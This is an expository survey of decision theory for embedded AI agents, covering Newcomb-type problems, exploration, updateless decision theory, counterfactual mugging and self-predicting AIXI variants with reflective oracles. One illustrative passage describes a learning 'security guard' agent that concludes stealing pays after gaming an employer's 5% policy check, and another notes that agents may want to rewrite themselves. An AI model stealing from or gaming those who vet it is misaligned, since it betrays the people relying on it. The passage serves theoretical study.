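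Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives the best case for the tickle defence, using a model of how someone deliberates about Newcomb's problem. While she is undecided, she treats taking one box as strong evidence that it contains the million, so she leans towards taking one box. As she becomes surer of what she will do, her action gives her less evidence about what the box contains. Brian Skyrms had shown that this process can stall. Once taking one box raises the probability of the million by only 0.001, that increase is worth $1,000 in expectation, the same as the visible money, and she gets stuck almost decided on one box. Huttegger replies that she should keep deliberating while her choice still carries information that she could uncover. If she does, the link between her choice and the million weakens further, and she ends up certain that she will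 take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends.

The philosopher David Lewis objected that decision theory should also advise people who don't fully know their own minds, or whose choices result partly from something other than their beliefs and desires. Huttegger thinks two theories should be compared in their best versions, but he accepts that the defence can fail for someone who expects hidden factors to influence her choice. The agent in the corridor gives such an influence a probability of only one in a million. But because the agent almost never chooses to go right, conditioning on a right turn makes such an influence nearly certain.

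*Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) looks for a stronger case against conditioning, with no tickle available. It points out that the usual story is inconsistent if everyone conditions on their actions, because nobody would then choose to smoke, and people with the lesion would not smoke more than others. In the paper's replacement story, half of all robots enjoy smoking and would gain 10 from it, while the other half would lose 1. A hunter destroys every robot that enjoys smoking, whether or not it smokes, and a destroyed robot loses 100. The robots use their preferences to calculate what to do but cannot observe them, and every robot occasionally smokes at random.

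A robot that enjoys smoking would gain 10 from it whatever the hunter does. But if these robots condition on their actions, they smoke only 1.5 times as often as the others, according to a commenter's formula. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being one of the hunter's targets, against 50% for one that doesn't. The extra expected loss is 10, which cancels the pleasure. If the robots that enjoy smoking used intervention instead, they would all smoke.

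Johannes Treutlein answered with different payoffs, under which intervention does worse. A robot that enjoys smoking gets 10 from it if the hunter destroys it afterwards, but −90 if it survives, because smoking makes it ill. Not smoking is worth 0, and the other robots never want to smoke. If a robot conditions on smoking, it concludes that it must be one of those that enjoy it, so the hunter will destroy it and smoking is worth 10. Under intervention, the chance of destruction stays at 50%, so smoking looks worth −40 and the robot refuses. Since the hunter will in fact destroy it, it misses the 10 it would have got from smoking. Another commenter defended the refusal, because a robot that can't tell which type it is would be taking a bad gamble. Treutlein attributed the problem to the set-up, in which a robot calculates with its real preferences while its beliefs treat them as unknown.

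His example shows that intervention can discard useful evidence. This does no harm in the corridor. A sound agent is better off going right, and the damage is equally bad whichever way the agent goes, so evidence about damage has no bearing on the choice.

### Filling in the missing probability

If the agent were certain of going left, the chance of damage given a right turn would be zero divided by zero. One way to fill the gap is a conditional probability system. As Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, define it, such a system contains a separate probability distribution $\mu_F$ for every possible piece of evidence $F$, including evidence that the agent thinks it will never see. The distributions must satisfy two rules:

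$$\mu_F(F) = 1, \qquad \mu_F(H) = \mu_G(H)\,\mu_F(G) \quad\text{whenever } H \subseteq G \subseteq F .$$

Under the first rule, the agent accepts the evidence as fact. The second is the ordinary product rule. Let $F$ cover everything that might happen in the corridor, $G$ the cases in which the agent goes right, and $H$ those in which it goes right because of damage. If going right has probability zero, the second rule becomes $0 = x \times 0$, where $x$ is the chance of damage given a right turn. Every $x$ between 0 and 1 satisfies this equation. The right path is worth $10 - 110x$, so one agent can value it at 10 and another at −100 without breaking either rule. We could also find $x$ by taking a limit as the probabilities shrink to zero, but the result depends on which probabilities shrink faster.

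Halpern and colleagues apply these systems to beliefs about causal models. In their example, an invented tribe performs a ritual before every sunrise because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They value a morning with the ritual at 9 and expect 0 without it. In the model, they would adopt the true explanation as soon as they saw the sun rise without the ritual, but they never skip it. The tribe already reasons by intervention, but its causal model is false. The same could happen to an agent in the corridor that wrongly thought the right path caused the damage.

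Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) shows how an arbitrary belief of this kind can survive in an agent that learns. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market. Suppose an agent uses its prices to choose between the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills. A trader with most of the money can push down the estimated value of the ten, using bets that become void if the agent takes the five. The agent then takes the five, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same next time.

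Garrabrant considers random exploration as a remedy. In the corridor, an agent that went right at random once in a thousand decisions would value the right path at about 9.9 and switch to it. Any rate above 21 in a million would be enough. But he points out that exploring can be dangerous, and that an action taken at random is a different event from the same action taken by choice and may have different results.

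## The security guard and the hidden card: when others respond to the policy and not only to the act

Random exploration would correct the agent at the fork, and could also have corrected the gambler and Ann the shopkeeper. It is less reliable when others can tell what the agent is likely to do and treat it accordingly, because an action tried as an experiment may then have different results from the same action done habitually. The agent can explore thoroughly, record every result correctly and still be wrong about what would happen if it changed its policy.

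### Exploring at random

The simplest way to explore is epsilon-exploration. At each decision the agent takes the action that looks best, except that with a small probability ε it takes a different one. With ε = 0.02, the agent that always pressed the left button would press the right one about twenty times in a thousand and collect about sixteen rewards from those presses. That is enough for it to suspect that the right button gives a reward more often than the left. If the same situation keeps recurring and the agent never stops exploring, its estimate for each action converges to that action's true average reward, however wrong the estimate was at first. Epsilon-exploration tries every action, whereas Thompson sampling tries only policies that some plausible hypothesis recommends.

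Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore. If it could, it might keep separate records for experiments and ordinary decisions. Every press of the right button would then be recorded as an experiment, and its belief about pressing right in an ordinary decision would stay untested. If it knew it was not about to explore, it could also work out its own action again, which would bring back the division by zero and the spurious proofs.

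They therefore suggest that an agent that is too sure of its action should take a different one. Garrabrant applied this rule to the market-based agent that took the five-dollar bill because a rich trader kept betting that the ten would pay little. The agent now takes the ten whenever the market gives that action a probability below ε. The trader's bets on the ten are then settled, and the agent learns to take the ten in all but a fraction ε of its decisions.

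In the discussion of *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), Garrabrant considers a safer agent that hardly ever explores in reality. Instead, it simulates worlds where its random numbers came out differently and learns from those. But this works only if nobody else learns from the simulated worlds, because otherwise others might punish the agent in one world for what it did in another.

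Garrabrant also says that a private source of randomness in effect gives the agent the counterfactuals of causal decision theory. The random number sets the action without changing what others expect, so an experiment shows the agent what an action leads to when others still expect it to follow its current policy.

### The security guard

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with an agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The employer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code. To put numbers on the example, suppose the employer checks the agent's policy every morning and hires it for the day if its chance of stealing is at most 5%. A shift pays 10, and a theft adds 5.

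The agent starts out honest and explores at a rate of 2%, so the employer hires it. After a thousand shifts it has stolen about twenty times. Its recorded averages, 15 for shifts with a theft and 10 for honest ones, are both correct. The agent concludes that stealing is better. It now steals with a probability of 98%, and the next morning the employer turns it away.

| Chance of stealing | Does the employer hire the agent? | Value of an honest shift | Value of a shift with a theft | Average reward per day |
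|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Yes | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 2% | Yes | 10 | 15 | 10.10 |
| 5% | Yes | 10 | 15 | 10.25 |
| 98% | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent compared the two acts under its current policy, where stealing is worth 5 more. To choose a policy, it needed to compare the values of the policies themselves, which are in the last column. Its records led it to expect 14.90 a day from stealing 98% of the time, but that policy yields nothing. None of its experiments could have corrected this belief, because it ran them all under a policy that the employer accepted.

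Once it is out of work, the agent has no shifts in which to steal or be honest. Its estimates therefore stay at 15 and 10, and it keeps the policy that leaves it without the job. To explore, it would have to adopt an honest policy for a day, and occasional random acts of honesty are not enough.

The outcome depends partly on how the agent keeps its records. Suppose it counts each day without work as a theft that paid nothing. After about ten such days, its estimate for stealing falls below 10, so it returns to honesty and the employer takes it back. Its experimental thefts then pay 15 again and raise the estimate until it begins another spell of stealing. In the long run the estimate hovers around 10, with two paid thefts for every day without work. At 2% exploration, the agent loses only about one day in a hundred. But its estimate averages results from two different policies and doesn't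 match the value of stealing under any policy. The agent still doesn't know why stealing sometimes pays and sometimes doesn't.

### Where learners end up

Garrabrant gave a formal version in 2017. The market-based agent again chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, but it also receives 100 times the probability its market assigned to it taking the five. This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows no more than the agent. With 1% exploration, an agent that usually takes the five earns about 104 per round, while one that usually takes the ten earns about 11. But the market can't predict when the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whichever bill the agent tries. The ten therefore always appears to be worth 5 more, and the agent ends up taking it almost every time.

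*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) develops the general theory of environments in which rewards and later situations depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. Its main example is a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they behave the same on both, and the experiment may favour careful driving. But once there are many cars that always drive carefully, and other drivers know that these cars never take risks, they start to cut them off. Journeys take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

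In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the closed box with the same probability $p$ with which the agent takes only that box. The closed box holds 10 if full, and the visible box always holds 5. The values are

$$q(\text{one box}) = 10p, \qquad q(\text{both boxes}) = 5 + 10p, \qquad V(p) = 5 + 5p .$$

For every $p$, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one. A learner that compares the two acts therefore moves towards $p = 0$, where it earns 5. But the policy's value rises with $p$, and an agent that always took one box would earn 10.

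Bell and colleagues prove a theorem about learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. If such a learner's policy converges, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, then the policy must be strongly ratifiable. This means that every action it takes with positive probability is at least as good as every alternative, given that policy. If some other action were better, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect that, and its policy would change.

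This condition is stricter than self-confirming equilibrium, where a player can be wrong about moves it never makes. A learner that keeps exploring also estimates those moves correctly, but it can still miss the best policy. In the guard's case, honesty is not strongly ratifiable, because an honest guard would gain 5 by stealing. Every policy that steals more than 5% of the time is trivially strongly ratifiable, because both acts are then worth nothing. A learner with accurate estimates can therefore settle only on a policy that keeps it out of work.

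A strongly ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in the policy have only small effects on the environment. The employer's sudden cut-off at 5% breaks this condition, and other environments that break it may have no such policy. Even where one exists, the learner may never reach it. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only strongly ratifiable policy chooses each with equal probability, and they prove that a broad class of learners almost surely never settles on any policy in this problem.

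They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the agent's probabilities, where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning. The learners kept switching their favourite move, but at longer and longer intervals. Their estimates were averages over all earlier rounds, including those in which they had played differently, so the estimates took longer each time to reflect the change in the opponent.

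Ordinary learning sometimes finds the best policy, however. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to the city where he expects to find the agent. In one version, fleeing to Aleppo has some value even if Death is there too. The best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which is also the only strongly ratifiable policy. In simulations, learners that reduced their randomness slowly enough reliably found this policy. The guard's problem is harder because the best policy requires an act that looks worse than its alternative for as long as the agent follows that policy.

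### Valuing whole policies

One solution is to experiment with policies instead of acts. The guard could draw a policy each morning, let the employer read it, and record the day's reward under that policy. It would soon learn that "never steal" earns 10 and "always steal" earns nothing. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work showing that learners of this kind converge to the best of the policies they consider. But the number of policies grows quickly. With ten situations and two actions in each, a learner needs only 20 estimates to cover its acts, but 1,024 to cover its policies, even without randomisation. The method also works only if the employer sees each day's draw. If he sees only how often the guard draws each policy, and the guard rarely draws "always steal", that policy will earn 15 each time.

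An agent that already knows how its environment responds can calculate the values instead. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that scores whole policies by the worst result it considers possible. They tested it on a Newcomb problem with 1 in the visible box and 10 or nothing in the closed one. If the predictor has accuracy $\alpha$, always taking one box instead of both raises the expected contents of the closed box by $10(2\alpha - 1)$ but gives up the 1 in the visible box. Taking one box is therefore better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55, and in simulations the agent switched at that point. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent could learn them.

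*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a learner that never estimates what reward an untaken option would have given. It considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner expects to get, the learner must keep testing it by taking the option it recommends, and may reject it only if the rewards fall far enough short of the promises. In one example that resembles the guard's problem, the first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and otherwise nothing. The second option is therefore worth 1 only to an agent that doesn't take it. A hypothesis that promises 1 for the second option fails every test, so the learner takes the first. These tests are informative because the reward depends on the choice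 itself, even when the choice is a test. Tests would be less informative for the guard, because the employer responds to a probability that a few tests hardly change.

There may also be a way for a causal decision theorist to be an honest guard. Suppose the employer runs the guard's program through one simulated shift and hires it only if it doesn't steal. An honest guard that can't tell the simulation from a real shift may think each equally likely. If it is in the simulation, stealing costs its real counterpart the 10 for the shift, and if it is in the real shift, stealing gains 5. The expected effect is

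$$0.5 \times (-10) + 0.5 \times 5 = -2.5,$$

so it stays honest if it cares about its counterpart's pay. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how far this idea extends. Under their conditions, an agent with suitable beliefs about where it might be can endorse the policy it would have chosen in advance, even if nobody literally simulates it. But their methods require others to respond continuously to its policy, and they show that in some discontinuous cases no reasonable beliefs of this kind will always work. The original employer's 5% cut-off is discontinuous, so their positive results don't cover it.

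### The hidden card

The employer responded to what the guard would do in a shift. Others may respond to what an agent would have done after an observation it never made. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an artificial environment that, after each action, simulates the agent on the same history with all the rewards changed to zero. If the agent would have acted the same way, its reward is 1, and otherwise it is −1. The reward therefore depends on how the agent would act after a history that usually did not occur.

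Ordinary secrets work in a similar way. In a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability $p$ that the card is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses $p^2$ dollars if it is low and $(1-p)^2$ if it is high, so he does best by stating what he believes. They play only once. Bob is in another room, so he can't see Alice's face, but he is very good at working out how she thinks.

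Alice sees that her card is low. If she shows it, Bob states a probability of 0 that it is high, and she loses nothing. If she hides it, and Bob knows she would hide either card, he states 0.5 and she loses 25 cents. Showing the low card therefore saves her 25 cents, but if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will conclude that any card she hides is high.

| Policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
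|---|---|---|---|
| Show a low card and hide a high one, as Alice may imagine it | 0 | 25 cents | 12.5 cents |
| Show a low card and hide a high one, in fact | 0 | 1 dollar | 50 cents |
| Never show a card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

The false belief is in the first row. Alice imagines that if she had held a high card, she could have kept quiet and Bob would have had no idea what she held. This would be true if she never showed her card, but it is false for someone who shows low cards.

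No policy does better than hiding both cards. Bob's probabilities are accurate, so they average 1/2 over the two cards, and Alice's average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[p^2] = \tfrac14 + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

Anything that helps Bob tell the cards apart increases the variance and costs her money.

If Alice played many times, she would soon discover what a high card costs her, but a learner that compares acts would still lose. Suppose it starts by hiding every card, tries the other act 2% of the time, and Bob knows its policy. It finds that showing a low card costs nothing while hiding one costs 25 cents, so it learns to show low cards. Hiding a card now costs about 96 cents, because Bob is 98% sure that a hidden card is high. Showing a high card costs a dollar, so the learner keeps hiding high cards. All its estimates are accurate and it takes the better act with each card, but it loses about 49 cents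 a round.

Alice can also show her card without believing anything false. She may know that she would have lost a dollar if her card had been high, and not care because it is low. She will never play again, and showing the card saves her 25 cents. Whether she has made a mistake then depends on whether her decision should take into account a case that didn't happen.

### Updateless decision theory

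Updateless decision theory counts that case, because it evaluates whole policies by the agent's initial beliefs. With $o$ for the observation and $\pi$ for the policy, the agent chooses

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_o P(o)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid o, \pi],$$

where $P(o)$ is the probability it gave to the observation at the start. Alice has four policies that don't involve randomising. Hiding both cards costs an average of 25 cents and each of the others costs 50, so she hides her low card and accepts the loss.

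Wei Dai proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai's agent treats the world as a program that runs the agent's own program, perhaps in several places. When it receives an input, it works out what would follow everywhere from each output its program could return for that input. It then picks the output with the highest expected utility, using the probabilities it started with.

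The agent still uses its observations, because it can respond differently to each of them. Dai shows this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. The agent has to state the probability that the next ball is red, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those that remain, which is 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same answers. The two approaches lead to different choices when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens to it after another.

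The best-known example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov, who also came up with the chicken rule, introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again. Before the toss, being someone who pays was worth

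$$0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and being someone who refuses was worth nothing. Now that the coin has landed, paying simply costs you $100.

Demski and Garrabrant treat the card game as equivalent to Omega's coin-flip offer. Alice gives up 25 cents with a low card to save 75 cents with a high one, just as the person who pays Omega gives up $100 after tails to get $10,000 after heads. The card game doesn't need a superhuman predictor who makes strange offers, because Bob only has to understand what sort of player Alice is.

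According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory refuses to pay when Omega asks, although it would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. Such an agent therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before it meets Omega. Supporters of updateless decision theory consider this a defect, because they think a good theory shouldn't give an agent reasons to replace it.

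Many philosophers see nothing wrong with the refusal. *On Functional Decision Theory* recounts the standard view that in some situations it is better to be irrational. It gives the example of a man whose blackmailer knows that he would rather pay than let his secret come out. If she knew that he would expose her even if doing so hurt him, she would leave him alone. On the standard view, paying is still rational once she has made the threat, and he is unlucky that she can predict it. Alice would likewise be right to show her low card, even though she would have been better off as someone who never did.

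### Cases the earlier self did not foresee

When an agent uses its initial beliefs to choose a policy, the policy is only as good as those beliefs. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*, a commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you expect to meet No-mega with probability $x$ and Omega otherwise. The policy of paying is then worth $4{,}950(1-x)$ and the policy of refusing is worth $10{,}000x$, so paying is better only if $x$ is below about 0.33.

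Others replied that No-mega is irrelevant once you have met Omega. But someone who sets No-mega aside because Omega turned up is updating on an observation, and it is unclear why they should not also update on the coin. Another reply is that the earlier self would have thought a meeting with Omega alone much more likely than one where No-mega is also watching. This reply is consistent with the theory, but it makes the right answer depend on what someone would have thought about Omega and No-mega before hearing of either.

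Demski and Garrabrant object more generally that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A Bayesian agent whose prior includes every possibility can do this in theory, but an embedded agent can't, because it has to think of new possibilities as it goes along. If a guard has never considered that an employer might read its source code, its earlier self has no opinion about how to behave towards such an employer.

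The same difficulty arises when the agent learns something by calculation. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, and a powerful predictor does not. The agent takes either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives $100 times the probability the predictor assigns to its taking the five if the bit were 0. The best policy is to take the five when the bit is 0 and the ten when it is 1, which earns $5 or $110, an average of $57.50. A learner takes the ten in both cases and earns $10, because it is paid for the prediction only when the bit is 1, when it can't change what it would have done if the bit had been 0.

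An updateless agent would use the beliefs it had before it learned the bit. A logical inductor can't do this in the same way, because its beliefs are market prices and don't come from updating a fixed prior. Garrabrant wrote that nobody knew how to combine the updateless approach with uncertainty about logic.

Dai later wrote, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, that he was no longer sure the theory was on the right track. The theory assumes that an agent can read its own source code and work out which other decisions depend on the same calculation. People can't do that, and Dai did not know how they should reason about such connections instead. He also listed how to define logical counterfactuals as an open problem, so an updateless agent still needs an answer to the question that the agents in the five-and-ten problem got wrong.

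## Agents that predict their own actions: what a self-model adds and what it leaves uncorrected

The employer could predict how likely the security guard was to steal, but the guard did not predict its own behaviour. An agent that predicts both its own actions and its percepts can at least represent what others know about it.

The agent also needs to predict its own actions to value its present options, because an action's value depends on what the agent does afterwards. For example, there is little point in starting a long book if one will abandon it halfway. AIXI avoids the need for such predictions by planning the best action for every later situation and assuming that it will follow the plan.

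That assumption can fail, because an embedded agent's behaviour is a physical process like any other. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's circuits and makes it misbehave. A robot that worked like AIXI would never learn to avoid those rooms. It plans its own actions but never predicts them, so it would keep going back in with a plan to behave properly.

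### A prior that must contain its own results

AIXI's prior only has to contain the true environment, which doesn't depend on what AIXI believes. If an agent predicts its own actions, its prior also has to contain its own policy, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that changing the prior changes that policy.

Working out the agent's policy and adding it to the hypotheses can fail, as the game of matching pennies shows. Two players each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose Bob expects heads from Ann, so he plans to show tails. If Ann adds this plan to her hypotheses and comes to expect it, she switches to tails. Bob's hypotheses now lack Ann's new choice, and once he adds it, he switches to heads. Ann then has to revise her hypotheses again, and so on forever.

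A single agent can get into the same loop with itself, since adding its policy to its hypotheses changes its predictions, which may change its policy. To avoid this, it needs a set of hypotheses that already contains the best policy for an agent with those hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses do not have this property. They include every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so they leave out any world with a second AIXI in it.

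### Three kinds of self-model

The simplest design adds a self-model to AIXI and keeps it apart from everything else. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed such an agent in 2023 and called it Self-AIXI. It has the usual belief $\xi$ about its environment, and a second belief $\zeta$, a weighted average of the policies it might be following. Percepts update the first belief and actions update the second. After a history $h$, the agent takes the action

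$$a = \arg\max_{a'} Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a'),$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a')$ is the reward it expects, with the usual discounting, if it takes $a'$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

Self-AIXI therefore optimises only one action at a time. But $\zeta$ learns from the agent's actions and comes to predict that the agent will optimise its next action too. Optimising the present action using that prediction amounts to planning two steps ahead. Once $\zeta$ has learned to predict two-step plans, the agent in effect plans three steps ahead, and so on. Programs such as MuZero similarly search through possible moves and train a network to predict what the search will choose. In experiments with simplified versions that real computers can run, Catt and colleagues found that Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

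*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines joint AIXI as an agent that treats its actions and percepts as one sequence and predicts it with a single universal distribution. This distribution is a weighted average over all the programs that might generate the sequence. The agent plans ahead as AIXI does, using this distribution to predict its percepts.

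Meulemans and colleagues' embedded Bayesian agents also predict actions and percepts together, but their theory allows any countable set of universes as hypotheses. The agent updates the weight $w$ of each universe $\lambda$ twice per step, first when it acts and again when it receives a percept:

$$w(\lambda \mid h a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}, \qquad w(\lambda \mid h a e) = w(\lambda \mid h a)\,\frac{\lambda(e \mid h a)}{\rho(e \mid h a)} .$$

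Here $\rho$ is the weighted average of all the universes. A universe gains weight whenever it gave the agent's action or the percept a higher probability than $\rho$ did.

Suppose the robot enters a room that it thinks has a 10% chance of being radioactive. It swerves for no apparent reason, which it does 50% of the time in radioactive rooms and 1% of the time in safe ones. Then a warning light comes on, which happens 60% of the time in radioactive rooms and 20% of the time in safe ones.

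| | Chance of radiation, beliefs about universes | Chance of radiation, separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| On entering | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After the swerve | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| After the warning light | 0.94 | 0.25 |

If the robot holds separate beliefs about its policy and its environment, it learns something about its policy from the swerve but nothing about the room. If it holds beliefs about universes instead, it can treat its own behaviour as evidence of radiation, which gives it good reason to leave. But it applies the same rule to a swerve it is only considering. If it had to swerve to avoid a hole in the floor, it would count the swerve as a sign of radiation before making it, like the agent at the fork that expected a right turn to mean damage.

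Joint beliefs can also speed up learning. Meulemans and colleagues measure prediction errors in bits. If an agent gives the true universe a weight of $2^{-30}$, its expected total error is at most 30 bits. Suppose another robot of the same make works in the same building. If the agent's policy and its environment each have a weight of $2^{-20}$, separate beliefs give the combination a weight of $2^{-40}$. Joint beliefs might give a universe where both robots run the same program a weight of $2^{-30}$, because describing one program takes fewer bits than describing two. The limit on the error is then 30 bits instead of 40. The actual errors may be well below either limit, so this doesn't prove that joint beliefs do better in every such universe. But averaged over universes weighted by the agent's prior, joint beliefs never do worse than the corresponding separate beliefs.

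### A rule that joint AIXI's predictor can miss

Joint AIXI's predictor can fail at a very simple task. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. AIXI soon predicts this environment almost perfectly, because it treats its actions as given and one of its hypotheses, that the environment repeats them, is never wrong.

Joint AIXI's hypotheses must also explain the actions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the predictor never fully learns the rule that each reward copies the action before it. However long the sequence has run, the probability of the correct reward keeps falling below a fixed level less than 1. The gambler and AIXI with a dogmatic prior correctly predicted the results of the actions they took, but this predictor remains uncertain about those results even though every past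 reward has followed the rule.

The trouble comes from programs in the universal distribution that run forever without producing another symbol. Because of them, the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.6 to the correct reward, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.39 to the sequence ending there. Wyeth and Hutter fix this by normalisation, which divides each next symbol's probability by the total for all possible next symbols. The correct reward then gets $0.6/0.61$, or about 0.98. They prove that with this change the predictor learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. In the environment that repeats actions, the missing probability must therefore have gone to the sequence ending and not to the wrong reward. They think normalisation is unlikely to work in environments with randomness,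 but the question is open.

The failure also depends on an adversary choosing the actions. Wyeth and Hutter allow for an adversary because joint AIXI's behaviour is too hard for any of its own hypotheses to compute, so they can't assume much about how it acts. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure. Those action sequences are not computable, whereas the best policy in this environment is to output 1 every time, which is trivial to compute. An agent that found this policy and kept to it would learn to predict its rewards.

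### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

For the hypotheses to contain a grain of truth, they have to include agents that reason about those same hypotheses. Ordinary programs can't do this, so theorists give them access to an oracle. The halting oracle in Slepnev's algorithm isn't strong enough, because it answers questions about ordinary programs but not about programs that use the oracle. Answering questions about those programs takes a stronger oracle, which in turn can't answer questions about the programs that use it.

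Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this regress in 2015 with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than $p$?", and the program may itself use the oracle. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be wrong. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$. If it answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed. Ann and Bob can escape their loop in the same way, by each showing heads half the time.

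An agent can use the oracle to estimate any such probability by asking whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Twenty questions narrow it down to about one part in a million. The agent can therefore estimate how any program with access to the oracle will behave, including programs that contain copies of the agent. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use this to construct a set of policies that includes every computable policy and the best policies for agents whose beliefs range over that same set.

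In their theory of Self-AIXI, Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's policy is among the policies it considers, but they gave no example where this is true. Wyeth and colleagues show that it is true if the agent uses a reflective oracle. Meulemans and colleagues extend the approach to beliefs about universes.

With a reflective oracle, it also matters less whether the agent keeps its beliefs about itself separate, because Wyeth shows that separate and joint beliefs then give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. The cleaning robot with separate beliefs can learn from experience that swerves and the warning light are connected, because it also considers environments in which a swerve makes the light more likely. However, it treats the swerve as a cause of the light rather than a symptom of radiation.

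A program can at best compute a reflective oracle in the limit, by producing guesses that eventually converge, and no one can tell how close the current guess is. This is still an improvement on exact AIXI, which no program can compute even in the limit. A more serious difficulty is that when there are several agents, the theory requires them all to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate players but reasonable for a single agent's beliefs about itself and its environment.

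Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. It is a predictor that averages over all programs in a certain class, and those programs can ask an oracle about the predictor's own predictions. They prove that such a predictor exists. Compared with a reflective oracle, it has some advantages and some drawbacks:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
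|---|---|---|
| What programs can ask about | The output of any program that uses the oracle | The predictions of the inductor itself |
| Programs that get stuck | The oracle assigns their missing probability to real outputs, in an arbitrary way | Their missing probability doesn't count |
| Priors | Agents can have different priors | All agents have the same prior |
| Questions to the oracle | No limit | A limited number for each symbol of output |
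| Planning | Can cover the whole future | Approximate, and only a finite number of steps ahead |

### What the agent learns about itself

Once an embedded agent has a grain of truth, the merging theorem applies to its own actions as well as its observations. An agent that always presses the left button therefore becomes almost certain that it will press left. But the theorem still covers only on-path histories, and the agent can't infer what would happen if it pressed right from knowing that it will press left.

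Wyeth asks what would happen if an agent with a reflective oracle read its own source code and so became sure of its future actions. Its prior gives every finite history a positive probability, so it would not divide by zero when conditioning on an action. He leaves open what such an agent would believe about an action as learning drives that action's probability close to zero.

He also tried to prove that an agent that trusts itself enough will act almost optimally. The agent in his theorem gives a weight of at least $1-\delta$, for a small $\delta$, to the true environment combined with its own policy. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can undervalue actions it doesn't take. Universes with almost no weight can cause this, as they did for the agent that Meulemans and colleagues locked into an arbitrary policy.

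In some games, other assumptions make up for what the agent doesn't observe. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in a repeated game with known rules, Bayesian players with a grain of truth eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. If the players don't know the game, the result requires them to explore. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if the players explore using Thompson sampling, the probability that each player's policy is close to a best response goes to 1.

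### Sink or swim

An agent with a self-model can also be wrong about what it would itself do. Wyeth gives an example he credits to someone writing as Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to get to the next one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown, which would be much worse than staying where it is.

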